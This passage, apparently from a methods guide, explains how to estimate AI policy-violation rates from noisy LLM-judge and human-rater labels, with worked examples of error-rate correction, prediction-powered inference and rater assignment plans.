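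*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* applies a similar idea to individual verdicts. It predicts each LLM judge's answer from the other judges' answers and measures the mismatch. It combines this mismatch with the panel's overall uncertainty and, where the data allow, with how much the answers change when the options are reordered or the rubric is reworded, to produce a risk score. On five benchmarks, majority votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items. The average error rate was 27% overall and 15% in the half of the items with the lowest risk scores.

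One of its examples shows that leaving out a judge can miss an error that all the judges share. They all chose the wrong answer to a Chatbot Arena item, so each was easy to predict from the rest, and the mismatch score was close to the median. The item stood out only because the judges' answers were unusually sensitive to the order of the two responses.

### Holding back gold transcripts

It is better to hold back some gold transcripts when fitting the model, so that the analyst can use them to test it. The analyst can then predict their classes from the raters' labels and compare the predictions with their known classes.

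If a model's violation probabilities are right, they should add up to roughly the number of violations. Suppose A, B and C have read 100 held-back gold transcripts and the probabilities add up to 20. Given these raters' error rates, the true count should usually be within about four of 20. If the gold labels include 30 violations, the raters are missing some of the same violations or using a narrower definition than the company's.

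The probabilities also need checking one by one, because a model can choose the right class and still be far too confident. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, measured this with the log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The table compares Dawid–Skene with a simple method that uses the share of votes as the probability, on three benchmarks where judges choose the better of two responses:

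| Benchmark | Number of judges | Loss from vote shares | Loss from Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.63 | 1.88 |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, Dawid–Skene's probabilities were worse than always predicting 50%. But the model still chose the right response slightly more often than majority vote on JudgeBench (70.9% against 70.4%) and RewardBench (92.7% against 90.2%). Its probabilities were overconfident, as we would expect when a model treats many related judges as independent.

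### Correcting a violation rate

A company that knows a rater's error rates can correct an observed violation rate without a latent variable model:

corrected rate = (observed − false alarm) / (detection − false alarm)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it for failure rates and assumes that the judge does better than guessing.

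Suppose an LLM judge flags 24% of 10,000 transcripts. On transcripts with known labels, it flags 80 of 100 violations and 20 of 200 clean transcripts. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, so the corrected violation rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20.

The gold transcripts must include some that the judge did not flag. If experts check only flagged transcripts, the gold set contains no missed violations and the judge's detection rate appears to be 100%.

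Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in all three rates. If o is the observed rate, p the corrected rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

Here n is the number of transcripts the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and violating gold transcripts. The standard error in the example is 2.7 percentage points. The method Lee and colleagues recommend, which includes a small-sample adjustment, gives a 95% interval from 14% to 25%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 23% to 25% and exclude the true value of 20%.

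About 95% of the variance comes from the gold set, so running the judge on more transcripts would hardly help. The false-alarm rate contributes most of the gold set's share because 80% of the transcripts are clean. Lee and colleagues suggest testing the judge on about ten gold transcripts from each class, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. For the judge in the example, their rule gives a little over two clean transcripts for each violation.

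Even so, the correction may not be worth the effort. An expert who labelled 300 random transcripts and ignored the judge would estimate the violation rate with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than using the same number of expert labels directly. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes and labels unlimited transcripts, it must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to do better, even when half the transcripts contain a violation. A judge that is right 95% of the time helps only when the prevalence is between about 6% and 94%, a range that excludes many safety problems.

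### When the gold transcripts are a random sample

Other methods make better use of gold transcripts drawn at random from the ones under evaluation. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's violation rate on all transcripts and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstates the rate on the gold set. Suppose the judge flags 24% of all transcripts and 25% of the gold set, while experts find violations in 21% of the gold set. The judge overstates the gold set's rate by 4 points, so the corrected overall rate is 20%.

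A tuned version starts with the experts' rate and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's overall rate and its rate on the gold set. The best fraction in this example is about 0.6, which gives 21 + 0.6 × (24 − 25) = 20.4%. The fraction is smaller for a worse judge, so a useless judge adds little error to the estimate.

With 300 random gold transcripts and the same judge, the standard errors are:

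| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 2.3 |
| Correction by detection and false-alarm rates | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0 |
| Tuned version | 1.8 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the correction has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. With 10% of the votes as gold labels, the correction's 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the range from 0 to 1, while those from tuned prediction-powered inference were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

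The tuned version was clearly better than the correction, but the judges seem to have added almost nothing. Each gold set had only 41 to 49 votes, which alone would give intervals about 0.25 wide by the usual formula. The judges' detection rate minus their false alarm rate was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their labels to help much.

The tuned version can be badly wrong if the gold set isn't a random sample. In the first example, one-third of the gold set was violations by design. If an analyst treated it as random, plain prediction-powered inference would give 24% and the tuned version 27%, but the true rate is 20%. The correction gives the right answer because it uses error rates within each class. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the gold set and the target set had different prevalences.

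### When the error rates change

The correction can survive a change in prevalence, but not a change in the judge's error rates. Suppose the company estimates the judge's rates from support transcripts and applies them to coding. The judge still catches 80% of violations in coding, but flags 20% of clean transcripts instead of 10%. If both contexts have a true violation rate of 20%, the results are:

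| | Support | Coding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Judge's raw rate | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| Corrected with support's error rates | 20% | 31% | 11 points |

The correction makes the false gap larger because it divides the extra false alarms by 0.7, the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. With a worse judge, for which that difference is only 0.3, the same eight extra points would become 27.

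Fiedler recommends estimating detection minus false alarm separately for each system under comparison, with an interval for the difference between systems. If the interval excludes zero, the systems should not share one correction, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. For the mathematics answers in Fiedler's study, the difference for Mistral Large was not significant. Gemma was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind (95% interval 3.0 to 15.6). The raw labels were closer to the true difference, putting Gemma 4.6 points behind.

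If error rates vary with something the analyst can record, such as transcript length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long transcripts, correcting each group and then averaging. Each group needs enough gold transcripts of both classes.

### When the models beat majority vote

Passonneau and Carpenter argued for annotation models in 2014, and Paun and colleagues compared several of them in 2018. Both studies used human raters. Recent tests on AI outputs show more clearly when these models are worth the extra work.

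Bonagiri and colleagues simulated ratings of six systems, with scores from 0 to 1. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in every setting. When 40% of raters gave deliberately bad labels, the typical error in a system's score was 0.09 for majority vote and 0.06 for Dawid–Skene. Without these raters, the errors were 0.045 and 0.037. The study's own method, which averages class probabilities, usually beat majority vote but did worse with only three labels per item. One likely reason is the shrinkage from its shared prevalences.

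These gains hardly affected the rankings. Even when 40% of raters were bad, majority vote ordered 98.8% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 99.7% for Dawid–Skene.

The real datasets have no true scores, so Bonagiri and colleagues measured how much the rankings changed across random subsets of the raters. MT-Bench has about seven labels for each of 960 responses, and its raters often disagreed. The average standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.26 places for majority vote, 0.22 for Dawid–Skene and 0.20 for the averaging method. All three methods ranked the systems in the same order when they used all the raters. A ranking can be stable and still be wrong if the raters share a bias.

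Every method was perfectly stable on ConvAbuse and QAGS, but each dataset compares only two systems, which are far apart, so there was nothing to improve. MSLR has six systems but only 39 responses and two raters. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene tied there at 0.50 places, and the averaging method was less stable at 0.59.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, studied small evaluation sets directly. The AGORA model places items on a continuous scale and gives each judge a consistency and a set of thresholds, much like a generalised Rasch model, so it has far fewer parameters to estimate than Dawid–Skene. Ahn used the scores of five LLM judges and measured the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings:

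| Items | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 news summaries | .521 | .555 | .556 |
| 50 news summaries | .526 | .529 | .550 |
| 360 dialogue replies | .672 | .695 | .705 |
| 50 dialogue replies | .668 | .678 | .696 |
| 19,725 translations | .416 | .423 | .426 |
| 50 translations | .402 | .399 | .409 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene lost most of its advantage over the plain average. For the news summaries, 86% of the cells in the judges' confusion matrices had fewer than five observations at this size, compared with 25% for the full set. Averaged over 30 other randomly chosen panels of five judges, Dawid–Skene with 50 items did worse than the plain average on all three datasets. Ahn used a basic version of Dawid–Skene, and partial pooling might have reduced the loss.

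AGORA's gains over the plain average were small for most panels, but larger when some judges were much worse than others. When Ahn added up to eight judges who answered at random, the average's correlation on summaries fell from .54 to .44, while AGORA's stayed between .54 and .56. An evaluator can look for such judges before collecting human labels by checking how unevenly the judges correlate with one another.

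Every judge in Ahn's tests scored every item, so constant differences in severity couldn't change the ranking. The tests show the value of giving better judges more weight, but they don't show whether correcting for severity helps when raters read different transcripts.

A simpler strategy is to keep the best judges and drop the rest. Li compared this with keeping the full panel and using gold labels to adjust its probabilities. Without the adjustment, selection was better. The three most accurate judges chose the right response on 80% of JudgeBench, compared with 74% for all 38. After the adjustment, the full panel had a lower log loss than the best three or five judges on all four benchmarks, and a lower log loss than the best ten on all but LLMBar.

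The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges is sound: if we know the error rates, a judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because we can reverse the votes. But the adjusted losses look too good. The full panel's loss on JudgeBench was 0.016. Every wrong choice adds at least 0.69 to the total before averaging, so at most about 2% of the choices could have been wrong. Rescaling the probabilities of a panel that was right 74% of the time shouldn't achieve that. It could happen if the better response had the same label in nearly every pair, because the adjustment could then learn to choose that label regardless of the judges' votes. Until someone explains these figures, they are weak evidence for keeping every judge.

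### An assignment plan for coding and support

The 1,000 labels per context in the opening example couldn't show whether A was too severe. The same number of labels can do so if the company spreads them differently. The plan below is for each context and also needs an expert to label 100 transcripts:

| Transcripts in each context | Number | Rater labels | What they identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, read by A, B and C | 200 | 600 | Each rater's detection and false-alarm rates, if errors are independent |
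| Random, read by two raters (30 for each pair) | 90 | 180 | Differences in severity within the context |
| Random, read by one rater | 100 | 100 | No bias alone, but they widen the sample |
| Planted violations, read by A, B and C | 40 | 120 | Whether raters miss more violations in one context |

The expert labels a random 100 of the 200 transcripts that all three raters read, without seeing the raters' answers. These gold labels reveal violations that all the raters miss and any difference between the raters' definition of a violation and the company's.

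The company should assign raters at random within each row and use the same question for coding and support. The planted violations should be of the same kinds in both, and the analyst must exclude them when estimating the failure rate. Rater A can still read extra coding transcripts outside this sample, as long as the company records why A received them.

Before labelling starts, the company should simulate labels from this plan to see how precise the results will be. With the error rates in the opening example, A and B would share 230 random transcripts in each context. A would flag about 53 that B passes, and B would flag about 7 that A passes. This makes A about 2 logits more severe than B, with a standard error of 0.4. The change in that difference between coding and support would have a standard error of 0.57 logits, so the plan would detect only a large change. A drop in B's detection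 rate on planted violations from 80% in support to 60% in coding would be about two standard errors.

The most direct way to estimate the failure rate is to group the 200 triple-rated transcripts by their pattern of votes, use the gold labels to find the share of violations in each group, and average these shares over all 200 transcripts. This method doesn't require the raters' errors to be independent. The standard error is about 3 percentage points in each context and 4.4 for the gap between them. If the system behaves equally well in both contexts, the estimated gap should usually fall within 9 points of zero, which is narrow enough to rule out the false 12-point gap in the raw averages.

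The analyst can then fit Dawid–Skene separately in each context, using half of the gold labels and predicting the other half. If its failure rates match the direct estimates and its predictions match the held-back labels, the company can use the fitted error rates to interpret transcripts that only one rater has read. Otherwise, the direct estimates are safer, and the transcripts to read first are those where the model's prediction differs from the expert's label.
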